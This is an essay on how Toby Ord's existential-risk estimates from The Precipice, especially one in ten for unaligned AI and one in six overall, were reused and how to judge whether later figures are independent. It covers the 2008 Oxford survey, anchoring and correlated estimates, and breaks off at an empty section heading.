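# How Toby Ord's one-in-ten and one-in-six risk estimates have been reused since 2020

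## What the 2020 book estimated and how to recognise a borrowed figure

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, meaning risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe could be extinction, a worldwide collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can ever escape. A plague that killed half the world's people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. People often equate existential catastrophe with extinction, which is only one form of it.

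Ord is a moral philosopher who worked at Oxford University when he wrote the book. His earlier research was on global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and he helped start effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. By 2020 he was advising the UK Prime Minister's Office, the World Economic Forum and the AI company DeepMind on risks to humanity's future.

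Later writing often repeats two of Ord's estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at one in ten. Other people have since published similar figures, but how much a match supports Ord's estimates depends on where the later figure came from. Aird (2020) raised this problem soon after the book came out, in the comments under his post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He wrote that if other careful estimates resembled Ord's, this might strengthen the case that the numbers are about right, or it might only show that people had influenced one another.

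### The table of estimates

Ord gave numbers because a phrase like "a grave risk of human extinction" could, he pointed out, mean anything from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. He offered them as best guesses that could not be precise and were open to revision. He guessed that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over the twentieth century was about one in a hundred, and he put existential risk in the present century at one in six.

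Ord's guesses for the separate risks are in a summary table, which later writers cite as Table 6.1. Host Robert Wiblin read most of the rows aloud in a March 2020 podcast interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). Aird discusses the remaining rows.

| Cause of existential catastrophe, next 100 years | Ord's odds | Percentage |
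|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
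| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total, as Ord states it | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows make up about 98 per cent of the sum, and the catch-alls alone make up more than a quarter. One covers dangers that nobody has yet identified. The other, as Aird lists its contents, covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird was surprised that both were so far above nuclear war. He also remarked that he knew of no other single source of estimates nearly as comprehensive. This partly explains why later writers reused the book's figures. In 2021, it was the obvious source for a writer who wanted a number for AI alongside comparable numbers for pandemics and nuclear war.

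Ord compares the one-in-six figure to Russian roulette, but the comparison is older than his book. According to the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the cosmologist Martin Rees had pointed out those odds in his own 2003 book about the century's dangers. A later author who uses the comparison therefore did not necessarily get it from Ord.

### Where one in ten comes from

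Wiblin asked Ord why he rated the risk from AI so high, and Ord split the question in two. He put the chance that people develop something more intelligent than humanity within a hundred years at about 50 per cent. Given that they do, he put the chance that humanity stays in charge of its future at 80 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent for losing control:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The second factor rests on a comparison with other animals. Humans, rather than orangutans, decide what happens to the Earth because humans have unusual powers of thinking, communicating and working together across generations. A system that surpassed those powers would take away the advantage that put humans in charge.

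Ord did not derive either factor from a model. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his 50 per cent reflected what he knew of the field and agreed with surveys of AI experts and of the public. The expert view he cited concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on the podcast meant AI smarter than humans. For the 20 per cent, he pointed to the people trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and, he said, are not that hopeful. Elsewhere in the interview, he gave a much looser estimate of the chance of losing control, between 5 and 95 per cent. Multiplying that range by the same 50 per cent gives 2.5 to 47.5 per cent.

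So the 50 per cent is already partly borrowed. Anyone who consults the same surveys will tend to start from the same figure as Ord, even without having read his book. On the podcast, he introduced the two factors with "You can look at my 10% as", which could mean either that he multiplied them to get 10 per cent or that he reached 10 per cent by feel and broke it down afterwards. In the book he describes starting from the experts' even odds, which suggests that he multiplied. The estimate depends equally on the 20 per cent, which has less support.

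### One in six assumes that people respond

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his one in six is his best guess at what will actually happen, allowing for the action he expects people to take. As AI and biotechnology mature, he thinks, there will be near misses and signs of power that nobody can ignore, and governments and researchers will respond. Many readers instead take a risk estimate to mean the chance of disaster if everyone carries on as now. Ord's guess for that case, with humanity mostly ignoring the risks, was about one in three. In the roulette comparison, the gun starts with two bullets, people probably take one out, and they could take out both if they made a serious effort.

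Ord suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure, since it measures how much risk a serious effort could remove. He kept one in six as his main estimate because he found "business as usual" hard to define: it could mean that current efforts stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present rate.

Someone who wants to know how much good a new safety programme could do needs a baseline without the programme, but the one-in-six figure already includes some of the benefit of such programmes. The same presumably holds for the one-in-ten figure. Ord gave two examples, AI and engineered pandemics, when Koehler, the podcast's second interviewer, asked him what kinds of effort he had in mind.

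### How firmly Ord held the numbers

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep his subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures in the book. Astronomers can state the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth, but whether humanity would survive is a matter of judgement, and the table records Ord's. He did not think readers who followed his chapters would feel compelled to accept his numbers. But he thought they would want to know what he believed, and that writing a whole book on the subject without telling them would be almost irresponsible.

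In the table's caption, which Aird quotes, Ord describes the estimates as right to the order of magnitude and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means anything from about 3 to 30 per cent. Aird was at first surprised that the range was so narrow, because he thought even the number of zeros might be in doubt on a subject like this. A commenter on his post suggested that the caption's two descriptions are nearly the same claim, since rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.16. This reading fits most rows of the table, but the entries of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 show that Ord did not always round to a power of ten.

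Ord allowed more leeway on the podcast than in the caption. He said that an estimate of 2 per cent for the risk from AI would not be all that different from his own, because it would take little evidence to move a person between the two and the sensible actions would be much the same. The book makes the same point about a sceptic who puts the risk at one in 100. Ord described his estimate as the average of a broad spread of possibilities, and he expected the large, uncertain estimates to change most as evidence came in.

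Ord and sceptics disagree partly about which probability to start from. Wiblin and colleagues suggested to Ord that an unprecedented disaster should start with a very low probability and stay there until strong evidence raises it. Ord replied that this is a rule for scientific debate, useful for keeping false claims out, and that a person forming a belief should start from a realistic figure. Two people can therefore accept all the same facts about AI and still reach very different estimates. If they both share Ord's starting point, they may both estimate about 10 per cent without either having learned much that the other did not know.

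This makes it easy for a later estimate to agree with Ord's. By the caption's standard, estimates of 4 per cent and 25 per cent both agree with his. Even an exact match at 10 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who guess tend to choose round numbers.

### What the AI row covers

Aird could not tell exactly which outcomes Ord was counting under "unaligned AI". He listed five candidates:

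1. AI systems that are not trying to do what their operators want, including systems that scheme to seize power.
2. Systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes.
3. Systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator.
4. Systems that serve the values people believe they hold, where those differ from the values they would hold on reflection.
5. Systems that do their job and still do structural damage, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

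Most of Ord's discussion concerns a system that takes control of the future. As Aird notes, Ord also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a world run by AI systems in the chapter, but he does not state whether the one in ten includes these. If it doesn't, his estimate of total AI risk should be higher than one in ten, yet no other row in the table mentions AI. The podcast derivation does not settle the matter, though "losing control of the future" describes a takeover much better than it describes misuse by a dictator.

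Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming that AI is an extinction risk, since a system that had gone badly wrong might keep humans around as the most interesting thing within its reach. People who survived only because such a system let them would still have lost their future, which is enough for an existential catastrophe. He also dates the catastrophe to the moment when nobody can do anything about it, which may come well before anyone dies.

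Yet in the same episode Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction, and the episode's web page advertises Ord's estimate of "unaligned AI causing human extinction". The episode was an interview with Ord in the week his book appeared, at an organisation of which he was a trustee. If people who had read the book closely replaced existential catastrophe with extinction that quickly, later writers who knew it less well are unlikely to have done better.

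### The two figures are one finding

The total in the table is not a second discovery alongside the figure for AI. Adding the rows gives 19.0 per cent. Simple addition overstates the total slightly, because it counts twice the futures in which two catastrophes would each have been enough. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each:

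0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × … ≈ 0.82

That leaves a total risk of about 18 per cent. Ord's one in six, or 16.7 per cent, is slightly lower, but the difference is well within the rounding of the table's rows.

Changing only the AI row to 3 per cent, the bottom of the range in Ord's caption, lowers the total to about 11.5 per cent, or roughly one in nine. Changing it to 30 per cent, the top of the range, raises the total to 36 per cent. No plausible change to the rows for nuclear war, climate change or asteroids would change the total as much.

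Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, quotes Ord's warning that the total is very sensitive to the top few risks, which are among the least well understood. Fodor argues that Ord greatly overestimates the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics. Aird (2020), in his public database of existential-risk estimates, records Fodor's alternatives as 0.05 per cent for AI and 0.0002 per cent for engineered pandemics. The pandemic figure covers extinction only, and Fodor asked readers not to take either figure very seriously. Replacing Ord's figures with these two lowers the total to between 5 and 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the catch-all rows.

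The size of the risk matters to Fodor because Ord's thesis is that humanity is living through a short and uniquely dangerous period, short because humanity could not survive many centuries at such odds. The chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16 per cent if the risk is one in six per century, but about 56 per cent if it is 5.6 per cent. The lower risk would still be alarming, but the claim that the period must soon end one way or the other would be much weaker.

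If a later writer gives both one in ten for AI and one in six overall, the second figure should count as half a further agreement with Ord at most, because it mostly follows from the first.

### How one person's number affects another's

Four terms describe how a published figure can influence later ones. They differ in how conscious the influence is and how much the later figure still reflects a person's own thinking.

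An independent impression is what somebody would estimate without adjusting for anyone else's view. Aird used the term for his own comments on the table. He said that just learning Ord's numbers had moved his views quite significantly towards them, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. But he thought it was valuable for people to also state their independent impressions.

Aird was admitting to deference, which means deliberately moving one's estimate towards that of someone thought better informed. A person who knows little about AI may well become more accurate by moving towards a careful author's estimate. The problem arises when a third party counts the result as a new opinion.

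Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen influences their later estimate, even if they don't respect the source or remember it. Someone who has read "one in ten" and then makes their own estimate may find that 8 per cent feels reasonable and 0.5 per cent feels extreme, and sincerely report that they reached their estimate independently.

An information cascade occurs when people each adopt the view of those before them, so that agreement grows while the evidence stays the same. Even partial deference can produce something similar. Suppose the first person publishes an estimate of 10 per cent. Three others each have an independent impression of 2 per cent, and each publishes the midpoint between that impression and the average of everything published so far. The second publishes 6 per cent, the third 5 and the fourth 4.5. A reader who averages the four published figures gets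 6.4 per cent, whereas the four independent impressions average 4 per cent. Three of the four people believed 2 per cent before they saw anyone else's answer, but a reader can't tell that from the published figures.

Aird warned at the top of his database that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures and talked at length. Ord's own circle is an example. Wiblin opened the podcast by saying that he probably would not be doing his job without Ord.

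### Five tests for a later figure

Nobody can look inside an author's head, so any judgement about borrowing has to come from what the author published. Five questions help.

1. **Did the author state the figure before March 2020?** If so, it cannot have come from the published book. An early date is good evidence but not perfect, since Ord had discussed the project on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017 and dozens of researchers advised him on it. Influence could also have run the other way: a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference had already put numbers on several of the same risks.

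2. **Does the author cite Ord or defer to him?** An author who writes "following Ord" has settled the matter. A citation alone shows only contact. Fodor cites Ord on almost every page and ends up 200 times lower on AI. A missing citation shows even less, because anchoring leaves no footnote.

3. **Is there a separate derivation?** An author who sets out premises, gives a probability to each and multiplies has at least done some work that others can check. The premises may still share a source with Ord's, as they will if the chance of AGI comes from the same expert surveys. It also helps to compare the parts. Forty per cent times 25 per cent makes 10 per cent too, but whoever arrives that way disagrees with Ord about both steps.

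4. **Do the outcome and the period match?** Ord's figure concerns existential catastrophe within a hundred years, whether or not advanced AI arrives. Somebody who gives 10 per cent on the condition that AGI is built has given half of Ord's corresponding figure, which is 20 per cent. The end date usually matters less. At a constant rate, 10 per cent over a hundred years becomes about 8 per cent over the eighty years to 2100.

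5. **Does the figure move when its inputs move?** If an author raises the chance of superhuman AI from 50 to 80 per cent and leaves the chance of losing control at 20, the product becomes 16 per cent. An author who still says 10 owes readers an explanation. There may be a good one. In The Precipice's *Errata*, Ord corrected the frequency of very large volcanic eruptions from one in 80,000 years to one in 800,000 and left the supervolcano row of his table alone, because he had derived that row from the correct figure. Ord has also since distinguished actions that lower a risk from evidence that it was lower all along, and an estimate ought to respond to both.

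A figure is independent of Ord's if it predates the book, or if it has its own premises and uses inputs that don't come from him. It is borrowed if its author took it from Ord, whether openly or by evident copying. Figures given after 2020 with neither a derivation nor a source can't be classified. Two figures agree only if they cover the same outcome and period, but even then the match doesn't show where the later one came from.

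### What ten matching estimates are worth

Statisticians have studied the same problem in combining expert judgements. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources with related errors, mainly errors that follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that when the dependence is positive, the value of each further source can fall very rapidly. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the case closest to this one, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because the experts share information.

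When all the estimates are equally good and every pair is equally correlated, the algebra is short. Let each of n estimates have an error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent estimates to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

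m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent estimates, so a listener learns only slightly more from all ten than from one.

| Correlation between errors | Ten estimates are worth | A hundred are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
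| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1/r because each forecaster's error has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging cancels the individual parts, since some people err high and others low, but leaves the shared part unchanged. If ten forecasters all rely on the same survey of AI researchers and the survey is wrong, their average is wrong by the same amount. The subtitle of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) describes Clemen and Winkler's result as surprising. Even with a modest correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of forecasters is worth no more than five independent ones.

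If Ord's factor-of-three margin is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale (the book does not define it that way), ten independent estimates of the same quantity would narrow it to a factor of about 1.4. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.8 would narrow it only to about 2.7.

The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative. Measuring the real one would require comparing many estimates with what happened, and no such record can exist for existential catastrophes. The five tests are a rough substitute, because the more of a group's figures are borrowed or share inputs, the closer r is likely to be to 1. At a correlation of 0.8, an eleventh estimate from the same circle raises the group's worth only from 1.220 to 1.222 independent estimates, while an equally good estimate from someone whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to 2.22.

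## The 2008 Oxford survey that supplied the earlier default figures

Before Ord's book came out, people often took their figure for the risk of human extinction from a survey of participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008. Aird bet that most of his readers had seen its results when he introduced his *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, which is close to Ord's one in six. If Ord based his total even partly on the survey, the two figures together are little better evidence than one alone.

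### The questions and the answers

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre where Ord later worked, organised the conference on global catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom published the results in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), the institute's first research report. Aird calls the respondents global catastrophic risk researchers, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe them only as participants in the conference, where talks ranged from insurance modelling to ecology.

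The survey asked for a best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each of eight causes, respondents estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, of at least a billion deaths, and of human extinction. They also gave one figure for extinction from any cause. These are the median answers:

| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
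|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

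Respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey rated weapons built with molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom) as great an extinction threat to humanity as AI.

The median estimate for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, whereas for a natural pandemic the extinction estimate is one-hundredth of the billion-death estimate. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

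### Thirteen respondents

Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered the survey. Aird found a count of 13 respondents in the appendix to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. The appendix catalogues 67 published claims about how likely existential hazards are. An earlier version of the catalogue, in Rowe and Beard (2018), *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, describes the survey without a count.

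If 13 people answered every question, each median is simply the seventh-highest answer. That is a weak guide even to what other people at the conference thought. Suppose the 13 were a random draw from everyone there. The median for the whole conference would then lie between the third-lowest and third-highest answers unless two or fewer of the 13 fell on one side of it, which has a probability of

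2 × (1 + 13 + 78) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.022

The range holds with about 98 per cent confidence, but it excludes only the two lowest and two highest answers. The 13 respondents chose to reply, so they were not a random sample.

The published medians may also be too high because Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, while admitting that some might have meant zero. If nine of the 13 respondents answered a question and the other four meant zero, the published median would be the fifth-lowest of the nine answers when it should have been the third-lowest.

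Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and named two biases in particular. Unpacking bias makes people rate a danger as more likely when a questionnaire lists the separate ways it could happen. The availability heuristic makes them rate an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind, as they would at a conference about global catastrophes. Aird adds that most people who make such estimates already worry about the risks.

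Beard and colleagues point out that respondents at a conference can influence one another. If any two respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.5, an average of 13 answers would be about as informative as 1.9 independent ones.

The survey was small, but a commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* grouped it with two later surveys and said each had "a decent number of participants", enough to expect the median to be close to that of the wider population.

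### How the figures spread

Aird links to three 80,000 Hours articles that refer to the survey. He suspected that the estimates had influenced major decisions by his readers, and he believed they had influenced his own career change. He expected Ord's figures to be used in the same way, perhaps for another dozen years.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the survey in a 2017 paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. But they warned, in a passage that Aird quotes, that its estimates were "likely highly subjective and unreliable", because the survey did not account for response bias and nobody had calibrated the respondents beforehand. Calibrating people means training and testing them until the things they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time.

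The warning mattered because the survey gave a much higher risk than the paper's other methods. As Rowe and Beard summarise it, the paper also modelled the annual existential risk from three sources:

- research on dangerous pathogens, at most 8 in 10 million
- biological and chemical terrorism, 14 in 10 million
- biological warfare, 5 in 10 million

These add up to at most 27 in 10 million. The survey's 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic, spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, is about 2,200 in 10 million a year. A funder who relied on the survey would therefore have valued the same proportional reduction in risk about 80 times as highly as one who relied on the models. The models also rest on guesses, including a deliberately cautious one that only one in ten thousand pandemics from pathogen research would cause an existential catastrophe.

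Pamlin and Armstrong used the survey less cautiously in *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. According to Rowe and Beard, the survey was the report's only source for the probability of unknown risks. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated a 0.1 per cent chance that an unknown risk would end human life or permanently wreck civilisation within a hundred years, and a 5 per cent chance of an event that might start a chain leading to either outcome.

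The survey did not ask about unknown risks. Some respondents wrote in "other risks" as a category, but Sandberg and Bostrom give no probability for it. The closest figure in the results is the 2.4-point gap between the total and the sum of the separate causes, which is 16.6 per cent when nuclear wars are counted only once, under wars. That gap is not an estimate of any risk, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total.

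Rowe and Beard reproduce a garbled reference to the survey, giving its title as "Global catastrophic risks survey civil wars 98.3". The extra words and digits appear to come from the row for wars in the results table, where the first two medians are 98 and 30 per cent. Whoever compiled the reference probably copied it from an automatic index.

Pamlin and Armstrong also listed the survey among their sources for AI, where their estimate was 0 to 10 per cent. Aird's database gives this estimate and the survey's 5 per cent separate rows, with no indication that one draws on the other. The survey also accounts for five of the numbered sources in the appendix by Beard and colleagues. Anyone who judged expert opinion by counting entries would count the same small group of people several times.

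Aird first assumed that people relied on the survey because there were few other estimates. He then found the appendix, which listed others that had been available but had not circulated. He had never seen most of them, though he had seen the 2008 figures many times. Beard and colleagues complained that researchers in the field often repeat claims based on poorly applied methods even where sounder estimates exist. They suggested that people seem to respond at least as well to an overconfident survey of a few "experts" as to a large, careful one.

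It probably also helped that the survey, like Ord's table twelve years later, put a total and a breakdown by cause on one page. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University now advises users of the two databases not to "blindly repeat these estimates as facts".

### Whether Ord drew on the survey

Ord very probably knew about the survey. Pamlin and Armstrong list him and Sandberg together as research fellows of the institute that ran it. He was also in touch with Rowe and Beard, who were cataloguing such estimates and reported a suggestion of his about prediction markets in 2018, two years before his book appeared. A citation in *The Precipice* would confirm that he knew the survey, but not that he used its numbers. Aird, who had read the book, noticed that Ord leaves out many or most of the relevant estimates in the appendix, but did not specify whether the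 survey was one of them.

Ord could also have been a respondent. Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers as grey dots without names, so their report does not show whether he was. One person's answer could have shifted a median only slightly. But if Ord did answer, the survey and the book are not fully separate sources, even if he never looked at the results again.

There is little sign that Ord borrowed his one-in-ten figure from the 2008 survey. The survey had no question about either of the two factors he gave for the figure. Respondents estimated how many people a superintelligent AI would kill, and their median for extinction was 5 per cent, half of Ord's figure. The two figures agree by the standard of Ord's own caption, but someone copying the survey would have written 5 per cent.

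The totals are closer, though how well they match depends on how one compares them. The survey asked about extinction before 2100, while Ord estimated existential catastrophe over a hundred years. According to Aird, the published appendix states that the survey gave no time frame for the separate causes, but he thought this statement was a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom's description supports him, since they asked about all the disasters "before 2100".

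At a constant yearly rate, the survey's 19 per cent over 92 years becomes 20.5 per cent over a hundred. The figure comparable to Ord's 16.7 per cent should be higher still, because Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Several respondents had such outcomes in mind, since they wrote in totalitarian world government as a separate risk, but the survey's extinction column doesn't cover it.

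A different choice of dates produces a perfect match. If the survey's rate held and humanity survived to 2020, the chance of extinction in the remaining 80 years would be

1 − 0.81^(80/92) ≈ 0.167

That is one in six to three decimal places. It is a coincidence, because Ord's century runs to 2120 and his outcome is wider.

The two totals may also differ in what they assume people will do about the risks. Beard and colleagues generally treat published estimates as assuming that people keep reducing the risks about as much as they do now. If the 2008 respondents meant that, their 19 per cent should be compared with Ord's one in three for a world that mostly ignores the risks, not with his one in six, and the figures no longer match. Respondents were asked for a "best guess", which better fits a forecast of what will actually happen, but they may have read it either way.

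The strongest evidence against copying is that the totals are similar even though nearly all their components differ. AI makes up more than half of the sum of Ord's individual estimates but less than a third of the survey's. Nanotechnology accounts for 5.5 percentage points in the survey, while Ord includes it in a catch-all category that he puts at 2 per cent. Respondents rated extinction from nuclear war ten times as likely as Ord rated an existential catastrophe from it.

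On this evidence, Ord did not borrow either figure from the survey. Anchoring is harder to rule out, since someone who remembers the survey's 19 per cent may adjust uncertain estimates until the total looks right. Nothing Ord has published about his method could show whether he did this.

Colleagues' errors are likely to be correlated, but people in Ord's circle gave different estimates, so their shared institution does not settle the question either. Aird's database records that Bostrom put the risk of existential disaster at 25 per cent or more in 2002, before he founded the institute. Armstrong, who worked there, told an interviewer in 2014 that humanity's chance of not surviving AI was between a third and a half, well above the range he and Pamlin published a year later. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped Ord build effective altruism from its beginnings, put existential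 risk for the twenty-first century at 1 per cent around the time Ord's book appeared.

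## Effective-altruist articles, courses and forum posts

A month after *The Precipice* came out, Aird wrote two posts about its figures on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he welcomed the table of estimates because it would help readers see where they disagreed with Ord and give them a rough sense of the odds. He also warned that people might anchor too strongly on the numbers, a danger Ord had not explicitly mentioned.

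Ord's view had moved Aird's own "quite significantly", and Aird's comments on one row show how. Ord rates "other environmental damage", such as running out of critical resources, as ten times more dangerous than natural pandemics, which Aird intuitively felt was wrong. He mostly dismissed this intuition as unfounded, because Ord argues that humanity's long survival shows natural risks to be small, although he knew Ord thinks this argument fits pandemics badly, since air travel and other changes have altered how diseases spread. He kept "some small portion" of his original view. On the two catch-all rows, he had no intuition that the number should be higher or lower.

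In the same post, Aird asked what the figures implied for people's careers, although he doubted that they were the right order of magnitude. He suggested that if Ord was roughly right, perhaps 80,000 Hours should write about specific dangers in the catch-all rows, and perhaps its readers should shift some of their work and donations towards them. He pointed out that Ord had estimated only the size of each risk, not how easy it would be to reduce or how many people were already working on it.

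### A database against anchoring

A commenter asked Aird whether anyone else had worked as hard as Ord on these probabilities, and how close their estimates were to his. Aird raised the possibility of a cascade in this exchange, which also prompted him to start collecting estimates. He published the collection in mid-April with *Database of existential risk estimates*, where he predicted that Ord's figures would replace the 2008 survey's as the ones everybody cites.

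Aird offered readers two spreadsheets. He linked first to one that lists the questions without answers, so that people could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. The other contains every estimate he could find. He hoped that a wide variety would "throw anchors in many directions" and that their effects would partly cancel out.

The blank sheet is a sound idea, but it came late for many of its intended users. Aird conceded that most readers had probably already seen a handful of estimates. The link also gives each reader a separate copy, so nobody else can tell who filled one in before looking at the database. A public collection of dated answers, each noting which estimates the person had already seen, would have been more useful for judging later estimates that match earlier ones.

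The full database can cancel out anchoring only if its estimates are well spread. In a version that Aird dated 20 May 2020, the AI section has nine entries. Five are about 5 or 10 per cent, a sixth is a range from 0 to 10, one is Fodor's 0.05 per cent, and the other two are 33 per cent or more. Someone who looks for a sensible middle value in this list will end up near Ord's figure, or at half of it.

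The section on total risk shows the same problem more clearly. The spreadsheet converts eight of the estimates into a chance per century, and the results run from 1.25 to 51 per cent. Their mean is 18.2 per cent and their median 17.6, both very close to Ord's 16.7. But Ord's estimate is one of the two middle values that produce the median. The highest value comes from Rees, who was answering a different question, whether present civilisation would survive. Without his entry, the mean falls to 13.5 per cent and the median is exactly 17, which is how the database rounds Ord's one in six. Removing Ord's entry instead gives a median of 18.1, so his entry alone does not explain the match. Even so, the match is poor evidence that Ord was right, because the eight figures differ fortyfold and measure different outcomes.

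A set of slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, covers most of these difficulties. It lists relying on "just Precipice" as a common problem, along with combining estimates of different outcomes and using only arithmetic means. It proposes a larger collection of estimates that is kept up to date, perhaps with weights for quality and several measures of spread. It also lists anchoring, information cascades and false impressions of agreement among the harms such a collection might cause.

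Aird later called the database one of his most useful posts. He had made it within two years of hearing of effective altruism, and thought it "kind of crazy" that nobody had made one before. The database made disagreement visible, because a reader who knew only Ord's one in six could now find MacAskill's 1 per cent a few rows below it.

### How 80,000 Hours adopted the table

In 2017, before Ord's book appeared, 80,000 Hours or its co-founder Ben Todd put the risk of extinction in the next century at 3 per cent or more, according to Aird's database. The figure comes from *The case for reducing existential risks*, which was long 80,000 Hours' main article on the subject. A later version of the article, which also advertises a 2022 book by MacAskill, reproduces Ord's whole table.

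In the later version, 80,000 Hours introduces the table by crediting Ord, calling his estimates "very rough" and explaining that they cover more than extinction. It also warns readers to expect high estimates from people who chose to work on these risks because they thought them important. But it omits Ord's margin of a factor of three. It also doesn't mention that his one in six already allows for people's efforts to reduce the risk, which matters because the article urges readers to make such efforts.

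Directly below the table, 80,000 Hours says the figures are "about one million times higher than what people normally think". The comparison is with a survey of Americans whose median estimate of the chance of extinction within fifty years was one in ten million. Ord's figures cover a broader outcome, existential catastrophe, over a longer period, a century. A footnote in the article says that repeat surveys gave higher answers, with the highest median at one in a hundred. At a constant rate, that is about 2 per cent over a century, so Ord's one-in-six figure would be only about eight times higher.

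Later in the article, 80,000 Hours says "the survey we covered earlier" gave over a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills more than a billion people. No survey earlier in the article asked that question, but the 2008 Oxford survey did, and three 80,000 Hours articles had cited it. Most likely, an editor replaced that survey with Ord's table in this article and missed the cross-reference. If so, Aird's prediction came true literally.

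The organisation did not then bring its own numbers into line with Ord's. It still derives a risk from AI by combining two answers from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, a 75 per cent chance of human-level AI within the century and a 5 per cent chance that the result is extremely bad:

0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

The text therefore gives 4 per cent for AI while the table gives 10 per cent, with no explanation of the difference. For nuclear war, the text suggests more than 0.3 per cent, compared with Ord's 0.1 per cent. The later argument about the scale of the problem still starts from "over a 3% chance of extinction". By the tests for borrowing, that 3 per cent is independent of Ord's published book, because it came before the book and did not change when his table was added. It also supports a much lower total than his.

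In a comment on the forum's copy of his 80,000 Hours article, Todd wrote that the data and arguments in *The Precipice* were more thorough and up to date than his own, and that he would bring the article into line with them if he rewrote it. Because he hadn't rewritten it, he normally sent people to the book or the podcast with Ord instead. He also thought the article had been influential while the movement was shifting its attention towards existential risk.

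A reader commenting on the forum's copy, titled *The case for reducing existential risk*, found "the 80,000 Hours data" striking. The reader compared the one-in-ten risk from unaligned AI with the odds of winning a lottery jackpot by playing for a hundred years, which the reader put at one in 1,300. The reader treated Ord's guesses as data and credited them to 80,000 Hours, which had reprinted them, without mentioning Ord. The reader also described the one-in-ten risk as "likely to happen during our lifetime".

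### Courses and reading lists

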